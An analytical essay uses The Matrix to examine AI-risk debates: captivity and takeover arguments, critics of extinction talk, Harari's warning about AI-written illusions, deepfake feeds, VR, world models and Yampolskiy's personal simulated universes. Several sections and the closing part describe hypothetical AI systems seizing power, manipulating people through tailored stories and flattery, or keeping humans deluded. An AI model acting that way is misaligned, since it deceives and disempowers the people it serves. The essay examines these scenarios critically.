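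This argument is persuasive where an AI would use people as a means to something else, such as power or good advice, but less so where its goal is about people in the first place. Eden, drawing on Bostrom, imagines a well-meaning AI that has no grasp of freedom or autonomy and decides that the best thing for humanity is to put everybody on hallucinogenic drugs. This AI keeps people alive, helpless and deluded, though it has no use for their bodies. The ten-detail sum leaves out this route to something like the pods.

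The website's reply would be that an AI could do far more things that leave humanity out than things that preserve it. But developers don't choose goals at random. They try to build systems that serve people, so a goal that comes out slightly wrong may well still involve people. Living humans may not be the most efficient way to satisfy such a goal, though, and on that point Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger argument than anyone who pictures a contented population in pods. Captivity is less absurd than the film's human batteries make it look, but few of the goals an AI might end up with would lead to it.

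### An enemy with a plan

The remaining objection is that *The Matrix* shows a contest humans can win. Its machines have a face, a purpose and a weakness that a gifted human can exploit. Neo defeats Smith, which is the kind of ending Bostrom thought audiences would pay to see. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a one-sided conflict. The publicity for their book compares a conflict between humans and superintelligence to a game between the best human players and a modern chess program, and says it would not be "close or even especially interesting".

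David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, describes AI risks that don't involve a machine enemy. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he worries about mass surveillance, manipulation and automation that script people's lives to suit companies and governments. He also thinks competitive pressure could lead everyone to results that are in nobody's interest. If so, people would have no central enemy to fight, unlike the resistance in *The Matrix*. An employer might, for example, hand decisions to an AI because a rival has done so.

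*The Matrix* is again a slightly better comparison than *The Terminator*, because its deceived prisoners are closer to Krueger's world than people under attack from Skynet are. But the film adds a deceiver, so Neo knows whom to fight once he learns about the machines.

The complaint has changed since 2007, when Yudkowsky objected that films make people ask who will win. By 2025 he and Soares were arguing that the AI would win easily. Their website addresses the idea that humans would be useful to AI without mentioning *The Matrix*, presumably because they now have to answer hopeful readers as well as filmgoers. Other alignment researchers describe the danger broadly enough to include the fate of humans in the film, even if hardly anyone expects that outcome. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, is concerned with AI agents that might leave all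 humans permanently and involuntarily disempowered, with extinction as the classic case.

### Critics who want to talk about the present

Other critics think both films distract from harm that AI is already doing. Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people with concerns about biased content that could be addressed and "people who saw Terminator too many times".

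Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, made the objection more soberly after Hinton's first public warnings, which they thought evoked "sci-fi blockbusters". They urged readers to notice when science fiction is presented as science, and to attend to the bias, discrimination and misinformation that AI was already making worse. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued similarly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, citing wrongful arrests, growing surveillance and deepfake pornography. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

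An essay on the website Brewminate names *The Matrix* among films about machines "hell-bent on human destruction", and treats the dread they inspire as a distraction from human greed and from the companies that use AI to mine books without permission or put automated note-takers in classrooms. The description is wrong for *The Matrix*, where the machines need their captives alive, but the argument about companies doesn't depend on it. Franzen (2026) also placed the danger with people in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, which appeared in September 2026 amid new extinction warnings from AI researchers. Franzen is less afraid that AI will kill everyone than that some humans will use it to oppress, hurt and kill others.

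Scholars have looked for evidence of distraction in expert interviews and in academic papers. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 and concluded that the dominant stories about AI "distract and mislead". The academics wanted more stories about ordinary uses, such as heating a house or caring for the elderly. Their opinions are informed, but they are not direct evidence about the public. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and politics on which any such future would depend. Bareis and colleagues argue that public attention is limited, so attention to one imagined future is taken from other futures or from present problems.

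That last claim can be tested, at least for ordinary readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some people read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, some read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which worried people more throughout. In the second experiment, participants who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.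 The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one danger crowds out the other in a reader's mind. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'", and nothing in the results suggests that it has to be. But five headlines are very different from a lifetime of films, and the experiments didn't measure how legislators spend their time, which worries Bareis and colleagues more. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a 2023 speech to the European Parliament. This shows that the idea has reached a powerful official. To show that it distracts officials, they would also need to identify a present harm that officials neglected as a result, which they can't do with a review of academic papers.

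People who fear extinction from AI also have a reason to talk about its present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents as part of a study of how to win public support for governing AI. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, while concern rises when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health.

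## The view that machine-made illusion is the nearer danger

The simulation in *The Matrix* can serve as a warning even without the pods that hold people captive. Harari and colleagues used it this way in a New York Times essay in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. They argued that an AI would not need to capture anybody, because people already live inside stories and AI can now write those stories.

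### From language to a "curtain of illusions"

The argument starts from people's reliance on journalists, friends, religion and art to learn about things they haven't seen themselves. Few people have watched a central bank set interest rates or visited most of the countries they have opinions about, so Harari and colleagues describe them as "cocooned by culture". In their account, culture consists of language, including sounds and images, and language has given people law, money, gods, nations and computer code.

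AI can now produce language of all these kinds, and it may soon do so better than people, just as it already plays better chess. It could learn which weaknesses and addictions to exploit, and form close relationships with people. The stories around them would then come from something that isn't human. A "curtain of illusions" could come down over all of humanity, and people might never tear it away or even notice it.

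The essay's claim that humans "often" lack direct access to reality is true, but it is too weak to support the conclusion that nobody could ever notice the curtain. A farmer can see that his field has flooded without reading a newspaper, and a shopper can see what bread costs. People with even this much contact with the world can check the stories against it. The conclusion requires the stronger claim that humans "never really" have direct access to reality, which Harari made a month later in the talk *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023).

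The comparison with chess is also weaker than it looks, because a chess player has to answer the computer's moves on the board, while someone listening to an argument can walk away, ask a friend or wait to see what happens.

Harari and colleagues cite social media as evidence, calling it humanity's "first contact" with AI. That AI was primitive and only chose which human-written posts people saw, but they think it was enough to polarise societies and damage mental health. They link to press reports on Facebook's internal documents and to a poll in which 61% of Republicans still believed that Joe Biden had not won the 2020 election fairly. The poll does not show that an algorithm caused this false belief.

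### What they keep from the film, and what they drop

The essay keeps the film's total illusion, its non-human maker and its victims who can't tell they are being deceived, but drops the cables, the war and the farming. It contrasts this quieter danger with the one readers expect from *The Terminator*, "robots running in the streets and shooting people." Harari and colleagues still see a risk of violence, writing that if an AI needed somebody shot, it could get humans to pull the trigger by telling them the right story.

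They also say *The Matrix* wrongly assumed that AI must get physical control of human brains before it can control society. This is a little unfair to the film, in which the machines win a war and then build the simulation to keep their prisoners quiet. In the essay, AI gains control through the illusion itself.

The pills in the title fit awkwardly with the essay's argument. Running out of blue pills presumably means that people can no longer safely ignore AI, but the essay warns of a future in which everybody has in effect swallowed one.

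The essay is less clear about who would do the deceiving. Sometimes it describes AI itself as seizing "the master key to civilization", and elsewhere the danger is that somebody will use AI for profit and power and wreck society by accident. The deceiver in the film is a machine, while the social media example involves companies that wanted people to keep looking at their screens. A reader could accept the danger from companies without believing that any AI wants to trap anyone in an illusion.

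### The two abilities that AI might not need

In his April 2023 talk, Harari argued that the danger was closer than filmgoers suppose. Science fiction usually assumes that AI must become conscious and move around the physical world as well as people do before it can threaten humanity. Harari judged that AI was far from doing either, but argued that it needed neither, because it can stir people's emotions and persuade them without having feelings or a body. Progress in robotics since then doesn't affect this argument.

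His example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after announcing in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari thinks Lemoine was most probably wrong, but is struck that anyone would give up a well-paid job for a chatbot, and asks what else AI could induce people to do. The case shows that talking to a machine can lead a person to make a serious personal sacrifice, but not that LaMDA was steering Lemoine towards anything, and Google gained nothing from it.

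Harari's first proposed regulation would require AI systems to disclose that they are AI. To make the point, he ended the talk by asking whether the audience could be sure that a human had written it. Disclosure would help against bots that pose as voters in an online argument, but it would not have helped Lemoine, who knew he was talking to a chatbot.

By 2026 Harari was putting more weight on what AI does than on what it writes. In Jiménez Barca's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), he says that a knife can't decide whether to cut salad or murder someone, but a drone with AI could choose which building to hit. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), from a London event in October, he still holds that "Everything made of words will be taken over by AI". But he now also warns against a race to superintelligence, arguing that nothing less intelligent has ever controlled something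 more intelligent, a premise the 2023 essay didn't rely on. "Chickens don't control humans," he says, which is close to Warwick's remark about obeying a cow.

The philosopher Slavoj Žižek greets readers of his newsletter with Morpheus's line "Welcome to the desert of the real". In *HARARI’S 2030s* (2026), he accepts the premise that language is becoming an agent in its own right, but expects the world of 2030 to surprise Harari's admirers as much as everyone else.

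### Deepfakes, loneliness and a computed universe

In 2023 the BBC's *AI threats* matched films to dangers listed by the Centre for AI Safety, the organisation behind that year's warning about extinction. It paired *The Matrix* with misinformation, *Wall-E* with dependence on machines, *The Terminator* with weapons and *2001* with misguided goals. Stephanie Hare, who researches the ethics of AI, told the BBC that *The Matrix* is a useful way to start conversations with clients about misinformation and deepfakes. From there Hare moves on to elections, stock market manipulation and civil liberties. Hare called the extinction warning "really irresponsible" and said that people who believe it should stop building AI.

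This is a good way to start a conversation, but a deepfake doesn't work much like the Matrix. It is one false item in an otherwise unchanged world. If a video shows a chief executive resigning, a shareholder can ring the company to check. Some of the harm also doesn't depend on fooling anyone. Deepfake pornography, which the BBC also mentions, can humiliate its victims even when every viewer knows it is fake.

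Soloveichik's anniversary essay describes people who choose illusion without being fooled by it. He grants that the internet and smartphones have improved life in many ways, but thinks that loneliness and depression show people walled off "in vats of our own making". He compares them to Cypher, since many would rather spend their time in "imaginary realms" than with other people. The comparison is apt up to a point, but Cypher asks the machines to wipe his memory, while somebody on a phone at dinner still knows that the other people are there. Soloveichik also quotes Agent Smith's boast to Morpheus about human civilisation: "as soon as we started thinking for you it really became our civilization". That line is closer to Harari's argument than anything in the film about pods or batteries.

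Virk (2024) goes much further in *25 years later, ‘The Matrix’ is less sci-fi than tech reality*, a CNN article arguing that the reader is more likely than not already inside a computer simulation. He takes Apple's Vision Pro headset, Elon Musk's brain implant and OpenAI's video generator Sora as signs that humanity will soon reach the "simulation point", when it can make worlds that nobody can tell from the physical one. A civilisation that got that far might run billions of such worlds. Simulated people would then vastly outnumber everyone else, so anybody should expect to be one of them. Virk began to wonder about this after a game of virtual ping-pong so realistic that he tried to put the virtual paddle down on the virtual table.

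A convincing video shows that a computer can fool the eye, but Virk's argument from numbers also requires simulated characters who have experiences of their own. Sora is no evidence that a computer can produce those. Virk also allows that people may be like Neo, with bodies outside the simulation and signals going into their brains. In that case the argument fails, because these people belong to the outside population and so can't outnumber it. Even if Virk is right, the conclusion offers no guidance about deepfakes, since somebody could still use them to rig an election inside a simulation.

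### Feeds with no cameras

In autumn 2025 Meta launched Vibes, and OpenAI launched an app built on Sora. Both offered feeds made up entirely of AI-generated clips. Users of the Sora app could record themselves saying three words and turning their head, and then appear in almost any scene. Axios' *AI video's empty new world* (2025) predicted a media world where "verification vanishes" and "unreality dominates".

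*You Will Die Mid-Scroll*, an essay published in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge in the days after the Vibes launch, compares the feed's audience to Cypher, "eating that juicy steak as their brains melt inward", and identifies them, half in jest, as Facebook users over sixty. It argues more seriously that the scrolling holds people and the individual clips hardly matter. If so, the feed keeps people watching whether or not they believe what is in it.

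A user quoted in Creator Science's *Sora and Vibes* had a different experience, saying that after one day Sora felt "like the matrix, or the sims" (*The Sims* is a game in which the player runs the lives of simulated people). The user found the feed dystopian, but the comparison referred to living out fantasies through a digital double, and the user suspected that making clips was more absorbing than watching them. People who create the illusion and appear in it have little in common with the film's captives, who live in an illusion that machines made for them.

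In the summer of 2026 the Turkish columnist İdris Kardaş opened *Gerçeklik ilgisizliği* (roughly "reality apathy") with Cypher telling Agent Smith that he knows his steak isn't real. Parolari's article on the comfortable prison appeared the same month. That September *Are We Building Our Own Matrix?*, from the Texas radio station KLIF, blamed algorithms, edited photos and feeds for "making representation feel like reality". Harari and his co-writers had feared that people would be unable to find out the truth. Several of these later writers seem more afraid that people will know the truth and not mind, which may be why they find Cypher so useful.

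Sora, the best-known of the feeds, did not last. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported in March that Sora was using a great deal of computing power while OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 26 April as the closing date for the website and app, and 24 September for the service that let other software use the model. A feed that its owner shuts to free computing power for other uses is not much like the prison in *The Matrix*. The closure is weaker evidence about synthetic video in general, which had already spread to other platforms. In October the digital forensics expert Hany Farid estimated, in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), that half of widely viewed internet content is fake.

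### People misled each other before AI

Harari himself says that humans have lived inside other humans' dreams for thousands of years, which raises the question of what AI changes. Pierre Lemieux's 2023 post on Econlib, an economics website, answered a version of the argument that Harari had written for The Economist. In the comments, a reader called MarkW wrote, "Attention is scarce, not text." MarkW argued that political content has never been in short supply, since millions of people produce it every day for free, and that people were inventing quotations from Lincoln and Einstein long before chatbots.

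Harari replies in the talk that a printing press can't write a book. Earlier machines spread ideas that people had thought of, while AI can produce new ideas and adjust them to the listener. Nobody can persuade a bot in a long argument about abortion, but the bot keeps learning how to persuade the person arguing with it.

Another Econlib reader, Dylan, gave a more everyday example. Dylan was stringing along a scammer who had sent a "wrong number" text message. In such scams, a person may spend weeks or months in friendly chat with the victim before mentioning money. A chatbot could do that work and remember everything the victim had told it. MarkW was unconvinced, asking how a bot would get anyone's attention when most people ignore calls from unknown numbers.

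Harari had already suggested an answer when he predicted that people would treat a single AI adviser as an oracle and ask it for the news and what to buy. A stranger has to persuade people to listen, and a false quotation on a poster is the same for everyone who reads it, but people open a chatbot themselves and often tell it what is on their minds. This makes deception easier and more personal, which is reason enough to worry about fraud and elections, though it falls well short of a curtain of illusion that nobody can see.

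### No single deceiver

A single system runs the Matrix and everybody inside shares the same world, whereas several competing companies make chatbots. Lemieux argued on Econlib that the risk is much lower if AI stays free and many individuals, companies and governments share it. He feared that a state in charge of AI would use it against disobedient citizens. Competition also helps people check what a chatbot tells them, because they can ask another one and each company has a reason to publicise its rivals' mistakes.

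But the companies may not be competing to tell the truth. Harari expects AIs to compete for intimacy with people, because a person who trusts a chatbot is easier to sell to and persuade. Two companies that want the same lonely customer might both find that flattery works. This would create many private illusions, closer to the tailor-made worlds Warwick hoped for than to the single shared city in the film.

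That reply creates a problem for the essay, however. The essay's main example of an illusion is that Americans "can no longer agree on who won elections". The people in the Matrix suspect nothing partly because everyone around them sees the same thing, whereas people who disagree about an election know that somebody is wrong. Competing illusions therefore count against the idea of a single curtain over humanity. They fit better with another claim by Harari and colleagues, that democracy is a conversation and can't survive if the conversation breaks down, which is alarming even if nobody is trapped.

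### Baudrillard's complaint

In *The Matrix*, Neo keeps illegal disks in a hollowed-out copy of *Simulacra and Simulation*, a book by the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard. The Wachowskis' staff tried to involve Baudrillard in the sequels, but he turned them down. In June 2003 he told Aude Lancelin of *Le Nouvel Observateur* that the film confuses the new problem of simulation with Plato's old problem of illusion (English version in Lancelin 2004).

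In the film, as in Plato's cave, there is a real world outside the illusion, and characters are either in the Matrix or, in Zion, "radically outside it". Baudrillard, by contrast, used "simulation" to mean a state in which images have replaced the things they once depicted, leaving no original to compare them with. In *The Sloppy Hyperreality of Sora*, Myers and Story (2026) give the example of tourists in Rome who look for cafés like the ones in Hollywood films. Such expectations help shape what gets built. A café remodelled to match the films still serves real coffee, and there is no more genuine café hidden behind it.

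This objection is a bigger problem for Harari and colleagues than for the Wachowskis. Describing AI's stories as a curtain implies that there is a reality behind them. But if people never had direct access to reality, it is unclear why AI's stories would be illusions when earlier human stories were merely culture.

Their best defence rests on checking rather than direct access. Officials can recount ballots, and a reporter can visit the street where a video shows a fire. Some stories survive such checks and others don't, whoever wrote them, but AI could make checking more expensive or people less willing to do it. Plato's account fits the faked fire, because the street exists and isn't burning. Baudrillard's is better suited to the feeds, where hardly anyone asks whether a clip shows something that happened.

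The film also partly answers Baudrillard. *The Steak of Lucidity* (Derrida for Linguists, 2026) points out that Cypher doesn't deny the truth but values sensation above authenticity. Leaving the cave was supposed to settle which world to prefer, but for Cypher it didn't. Yet he wants to forget he ever left, which suggests that the difference between the two worlds still bothers him.

Baudrillard thought that Disneyland's obvious fakery made the rest of Los Angeles look real by comparison. Myers and Story wonder whether AI feeds might do the opposite by making some viewers so distrustful of all media that they look for experience elsewhere. They expect this mainly of people who understand the technology, and they note that "touch grass", the usual advice to go outside, is itself a meme.

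## Virtual-reality builders and critics on the film

The people who build virtual-reality (VR) headsets have been trying to make the kind of convincing false world that critics of feeds and chatbots fear. Palmer Luckey invented the Oculus Rift headset in his teens and founded a company that Facebook later bought. In 2015 he said that VR had never been only about games, and that *The Matrix* and *Snow Crash*, Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel, were about "a parallel digital world that exists alongside our own", where people talk and play together. *Palmer Luckey Wants to Build the Matrix* (2015), a Reality Prime blog post that quoted him, sympathized with the ambition because its author had once wanted to build something similar, but called him "a bit off base with a few things".

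Luckey's description of a virtual world alongside the real one fits *Snow Crash* better than *The Matrix*. People in the novel put on goggles and know where they are, while hardly anyone in the Matrix knows that another world exists. The exceptions are Morpheus's crew, who enter the simulation from their ship when they have a reason to, leave by telephone line, and practise fighting in separate training programs. A founder who wants to build the Matrix presumably wants people to be able to come and go as the crew do, without agents hunting them.

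### The film as a technical target

In March 2016 Luckey told the American broadcaster NPR that VR would be the last major computing platform. "Once you have perfect virtual reality, what else are you supposed to perfect?" he asked in the interview, which Michigan Public (2016) carried. If a machine can simulate anything a person could experience, it can also simulate any later gadget. This argument assumes that VR can become perfect, and Luckey had been cautious about that. Before the Rift went on sale, according to the website Lecce360, he told the magazine Game Informer that some of the breakthroughs were at least ten years away and that VR might never reach the film's level.

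Luckey also had to answer people who found the goal alarming. Tom's Hardware's *Oculus VR Founder Palmer Luckey On The State And Future Of VR*, from a 2015 trade fair, introduced his views on a "Matrix-ish future" as "anti-FUD", industry slang for opposing fear, uncertainty and doubt.

Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve, told the games site IGN that "We're way closer to The Matrix than people realize." TechRaptor's *Gabe Newell 'Spending a Lot of Time' on Brain-Computer Interfaces* covered the interview in March 2020. Newell was talking about devices that connect directly to the brain. VentureBeat reports that he expected links to the motor cortex, which directs movement, and the visual cortex, which handles sight, to be "way easier than people expected". He added that the film misses the technical subtleties and how weird life with such devices will be. GameSpot's *We're Way Closer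 To The Matrix Than People Realize* clarified that he meant the film's technology, not its enslavement of humans.

Newell mentioned links to the motor cortex and the visual cortex. The motor link has to detect what somebody is trying to do, and the brain-chip trial that Virk described shows that this can work. The visual link would have to produce, many times a second, the brain activity that a whole scene normally causes. Newell gave no date, so nobody can say that he was wrong, but success with the motor link is weak evidence that the visual one will work.

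### The metaverse and its missing residents

*Snow Crash* also supplied the word "metaverse", for a shared virtual world that people visit through computers. In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta and made building one its main ambition. A critic who has *The Matrix* in mind would naturally worry about who owns such a world. A company that makes the headset, runs its app store and owns the virtual rooms where people meet can decide who gets in, what they see there and what it records about them. This worry applies James Pryor's complaint about the Matrix, that its residents lack political freedom, to a business.

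Unlike the people in the pods, customers can leave. But they may lose touch with friends and give up things they have already paid for, so the worry about ownership remains. Because they can leave, it is the familiar worry about a company with too much power over its customers, and it has familiar answers, such as rules that let people take their contacts and purchases to a competitor.

So far the larger obstacle to the metaverse has been that too few people want to use it. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports that Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes headsets and AI glasses, took in $443 million in the third quarter of 2026, 6% less than a year earlier. Meta blamed lower sales of its Quest headsets, partly offset by growth in AI glasses. The division's operating loss was $4.13 billion, more than nine times its revenue. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division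 lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) reports the previous quarter's loss and puts the division's total losses at close to $88 billion.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October that the company would "only ship new devices when we have major breakthroughs" in VR. Meta will slow its VR investment to prioritize what it calls personal superintelligence. It expects Reality Labs to lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, as spending shifts towards AI.

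Meta's next VR device, due in spring 2027, is a pair of glasses that weighs about 100 grams, costs $1,299.99 and connects by cable to a separate computer. *Meta tries to resurrect the metaverse with its new VR Glasses* (Wheatley, 2026) treats the glasses as a revival of the company's metaverse project. According to Output Lag, Meta is promoting them as a personal cinema, a courtside seat and a workspace, which are much more modest uses than a parallel world.

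These sales are decent evidence that today's headsets don't hold people captive. They are weaker evidence about lighter, cheaper headsets with better virtual worlds, which Meta is still willing to lose billions of dollars a year trying to build.

### How a world model makes a scene

Designers usually have to build those worlds by hand, which is slow and expensive. A *world model*, in this sense, is an AI system that can avoid this by generating a scene people can explore and updating it as they act. In *The Matrix: Infinite-Horizon World Generation*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present a world model named after the film. They opened the paper with Morpheus's description of the simulation and called their work "an initial step" towards the vision in it.

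A user of their system might drive a car along a desert road. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The user presses W on the keyboard.
2. The software translates the key into a sentence, "The car is driving forward".
3. The model generates the next few frames of video, guided by that sentence and the frames just before.
4. The new frames appear on the screen and also become part of the material for the following ones.
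5. The user presses another key, and the cycle repeats.

The third step relies on *diffusion*, in which a model starts with random visual noise and gradually removes it until a picture emerges. Feng and colleagues keep the frames in a queue, with nearly clean frames at the front and pure noise at the back. Whenever the front of the queue is ready to show, the system adds fresh noise at the back, so the video never has to stop.

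The researchers trained the model on footage from two video games, *Forza Horizon 5* and *Cyberpunk 2077*, along with unlabelled film of places such as Tokyo streets. It could then show a BMW driving through an office, a scene that appeared nowhere in the training data. At first it produced only 0.8 frames a second. A last stage of training cut the number of noise-removing steps and raised the rate to between 8 and 16 frames a second at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels).

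The "infinite" in the paper's title refers to the length of the video, and the system produced unbroken sequences an hour long. But to keep the computation manageable, it takes account of only a limited stretch of recent video, so a driver who went round the block for ten minutes might not find the same shops.

*Genie 2* (Willison, 2024) gives a blunter example from Oasis, an AI imitation of the building game *Minecraft*. Whenever a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model failed to preserve the player's previous location and produced a new world. This is a much larger glitch than the one in *The Matrix*, where Neo sees the same black cat walk past twice and learns that the machines have changed something.

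### Why the scenes drift

A second difficulty, besides losing track, is that errors accumulate because each new frame depends on earlier ones. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that this makes generating a world frame by frame harder than generating a complete video. At 24 frames a second, a minute takes 1,440 frames. If every frame were 99.9% as accurate as the last, accuracy would fall to about 24% after a minute. Real errors don't accumulate so regularly, but the calculation shows why a system that looks flawless for five seconds may produce badly flawed images by the end of a minute.

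One remedy is to store parts of earlier frames and reuse them when needed. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cuts past frames into small patches and works out where each patch sits in three-dimensional space. When the user turns back towards a place, the system calculates which patches should be in view and keeps the nearest surface wherever two overlap. The model then fills the gaps with new material. People and other moving things need separate treatment because they may have moved since they were last in view. For these, the system keeps reference images that preserve their appearance and leave their position free to change.

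This version produces 720p video at up to 20 frames a second on a single graphics processor, for about a minute. An earlier version, *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026), already combined long-term memory with real-time 720p video.

### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the best-known series of world models. Genie 2, from December 2024, reached 360p and let people move about for 10 to 20 seconds, according to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025). Genie 3 followed in August 2025 at 720p and 24 frames a second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that its worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory went back about one minute. Trees beside a building, for instance, stayed the same when the user looked away and back.

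Google's Genie 4 adds sound, including characters who can talk to the user, and lets people change the weather or add characters by typing while the scene runs. Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced its release on 18 November to subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan in *Genie 4 is now available*. A day later, Google opened it to software developers at 720p (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026).

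Genie 4 doesn't run for longer than Genie 3. In October, gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) gave its limit as roughly two minutes, but Google DeepMind's own page, *Genie 4*, puts it at "around a minute". Genie 3 can now run for up to three minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). Google DeepMind also warns that details still drift, especially in longer sessions and after several complicated edits.

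| | The Matrix in the film | A VR headset | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses covered | All of them, through the brain | Sight and hearing, and a little touch through hand controllers | Sight and hearing, on an ordinary screen |
| Length of a stay | Usually a lifetime | Until the wearer takes it off | Around a minute |
| Awareness | Almost nobody knows | The wearer put it on | The user asked for the scene |
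| Exit | Only with help from outside | Lift off the headset | Close the program |
| Who controls the content | The machines | The headset company and the makers of each program | The user, within Google's safety rules |

The film describes current VR poorly on the first four rows of the table. It is closer on the fifth, because a headset wearer, like the film's prisoners, lives by rules that somebody else wrote. Better pictures would change the first row, but wearers would still know they were in a simulation and could still leave it. Morpheus's crew know that their training programs are simulations, and nobody would call those programs a prison. A person who knows that a perfect simulation is a simulation is in the same position.

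Genie 4 also lacks the other people who populate the simulation in The Matrix. In the film, a whole city of people see the same traffic and can discuss it afterwards. Google DeepMind lists interaction among several users or independent characters as an unsolved research problem.

World models may be more for machines than for people. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe them as a step towards artificial general intelligence, because AI agents can practise in an unlimited supply of generated worlds. They tested Genie 3 with SIMA, an agent built for virtual settings. They gave SIMA a goal and let it move around while Genie 3, which had no information about the goal, generated the results of its actions. Here humans are putting software in a simulation to train it, whereas in the film machines put humans in one to draw power from them.

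### A separate universe for everyone

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has proposed simulated worlds as a way to make AI safe for people who disagree. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) begins by dividing the problem of aligning a very capable AI with human values into three parts: finding out what each person values, combining the results in a way everybody can accept, and building a system that acts on them. He assumes the first part will be solved and mostly sets aside the third. He thinks the second is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests.

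Work on voting, some of which he cites, shows one reason why. Suppose three friends are choosing a place to live together:

- The first prefers mountains to the sea, and the sea to the city.
- The second prefers the sea to the city, and the city to mountains.
- The third prefers the city to mountains, and mountains to the sea.

Two of the three prefer mountains to the sea, two prefer the sea to the city, and two prefer the city to mountains. Whichever place they pick, a majority would rather be somewhere else. An AI acting for all of humanity would face the same problem with billions of people and much higher stakes.

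Yampolskiy proposes giving each person an "individual simulated universe" instead of looking for one place to suit everyone. A superintelligent AI would run each universe and keep adjusting it to its resident's values. One friend could have mountains and another the sea, and nobody would have to compromise. A resident could be a king, a slave or a villain, and could undo choices that turned out badly. Nobody inside could tell these universes from the physical world. Two people could share one if they agreed on a set of values, with a "divorce" option if they stopped agreeing.

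The plan closely resembles the film's pods. In one version, people keep their biological bodies and "robotic systems take care of their bodies' biological needs" while they experience the simulation. Yampolskiy also thinks it would probably be desirable for residents to forget they are in a simulation, to spare them the feeling that nothing outside their own minds is real. Cypher asks for much the same treatment. Unlike the film's machines, Yampolskiy's AI would serve its residents instead of using them, and each resident would have a private world, as Warwick hoped.

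Yampolskiy raises several difficulties himself. Some people have extreme preferences, such as stopping others from living as they like, and might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world. A superintelligence would have to act as the "operating system" for the physical world and share out its resources. A measure of residents' satisfaction would be hard to design and easy to abuse. Living in a "fake" world might also affect people's wellbeing, even if they couldn't tell it was fake.

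The philosopher David Chalmers partly answers that last worry. His paper *The Virtual and the Real* (2017), which Yampolskiy cites only on whether realistic simulated universes are possible, argues that virtual objects are real things made of data. If Chalmers is right, a simulated house is not fake, and its resident isn't deceived merely because it is digital. This helps a resident who knows the facts much more than one who has forgotten them and thinks the other people in the house are conscious.

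In Yampolskiy's plan, the simulated people would be *philosophical zombies*, which behave exactly like human beings but have no experiences. They have to be, because otherwise a resident who chose to be a villain would have real victims. But many of the things people want involve a particular person. A mother who wants her daughter to be happy doesn't want a happy copy while her real daughter is miserable in another universe. If she forgot that the daughter with her was a copy, she still wouldn't have what she wanted, though she wouldn't notice.

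Preferences about the truth have the same problem. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who imagines residents of such paradises asking for adventure, non-stop sex or a proof that P ≠ NP, which would settle a famous open problem about what computers can solve efficiently. A simulation can supply the adventure and the sex, but if no such proof exists, it can only give residents the feeling of having read one.

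Yampolskiy claims that his approach is better for everyone except people who want others' values to go unmet. But the mother and the mathematician are also exceptions, and neither wishes anyone harm. When people care about each other, or about what happens to real forests and countries, their wishes can conflict in the physical world, and somebody has to settle the conflict. Separate universes were meant to avoid that problem. The proposal could still reduce the number of conflicts, since many are over things like a sea view, which each person could have in their own universe. Yampolskiy also allows that it might be only one part of a larger scheme.

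Yampolskiy's safety claim is harder to defend. He writes that if one of these AIs fails, the damage stays inside its simulated universe. That may be true of a fault in a single universe, but every resident would also depend on the superintelligence that runs the physical world and on the robots that feed the bodies. He recommends that residents forget this arrangement for their peace of mind, but then the people with the most reason to notice a failure could not even ask for an inspection.

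## Whether AI risk lies in hostility, side effects or gradual loss of control

Researchers have described several ways that people outside a simulation might come to depend on AI as heavily as the residents of Yampolskiy's universes do. AI systems might seize power because it helps them achieve whatever other goals they have. They might pursue targets that only roughly match what people care about. Or companies and governments might gradually stop needing people, who would then lose their influence over both.

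None of these accounts requires a machine that despises humanity the way Agent Smith does. They differ on whether humans survive, whether anyone deceives them, and whether anything intends to subjugate them.

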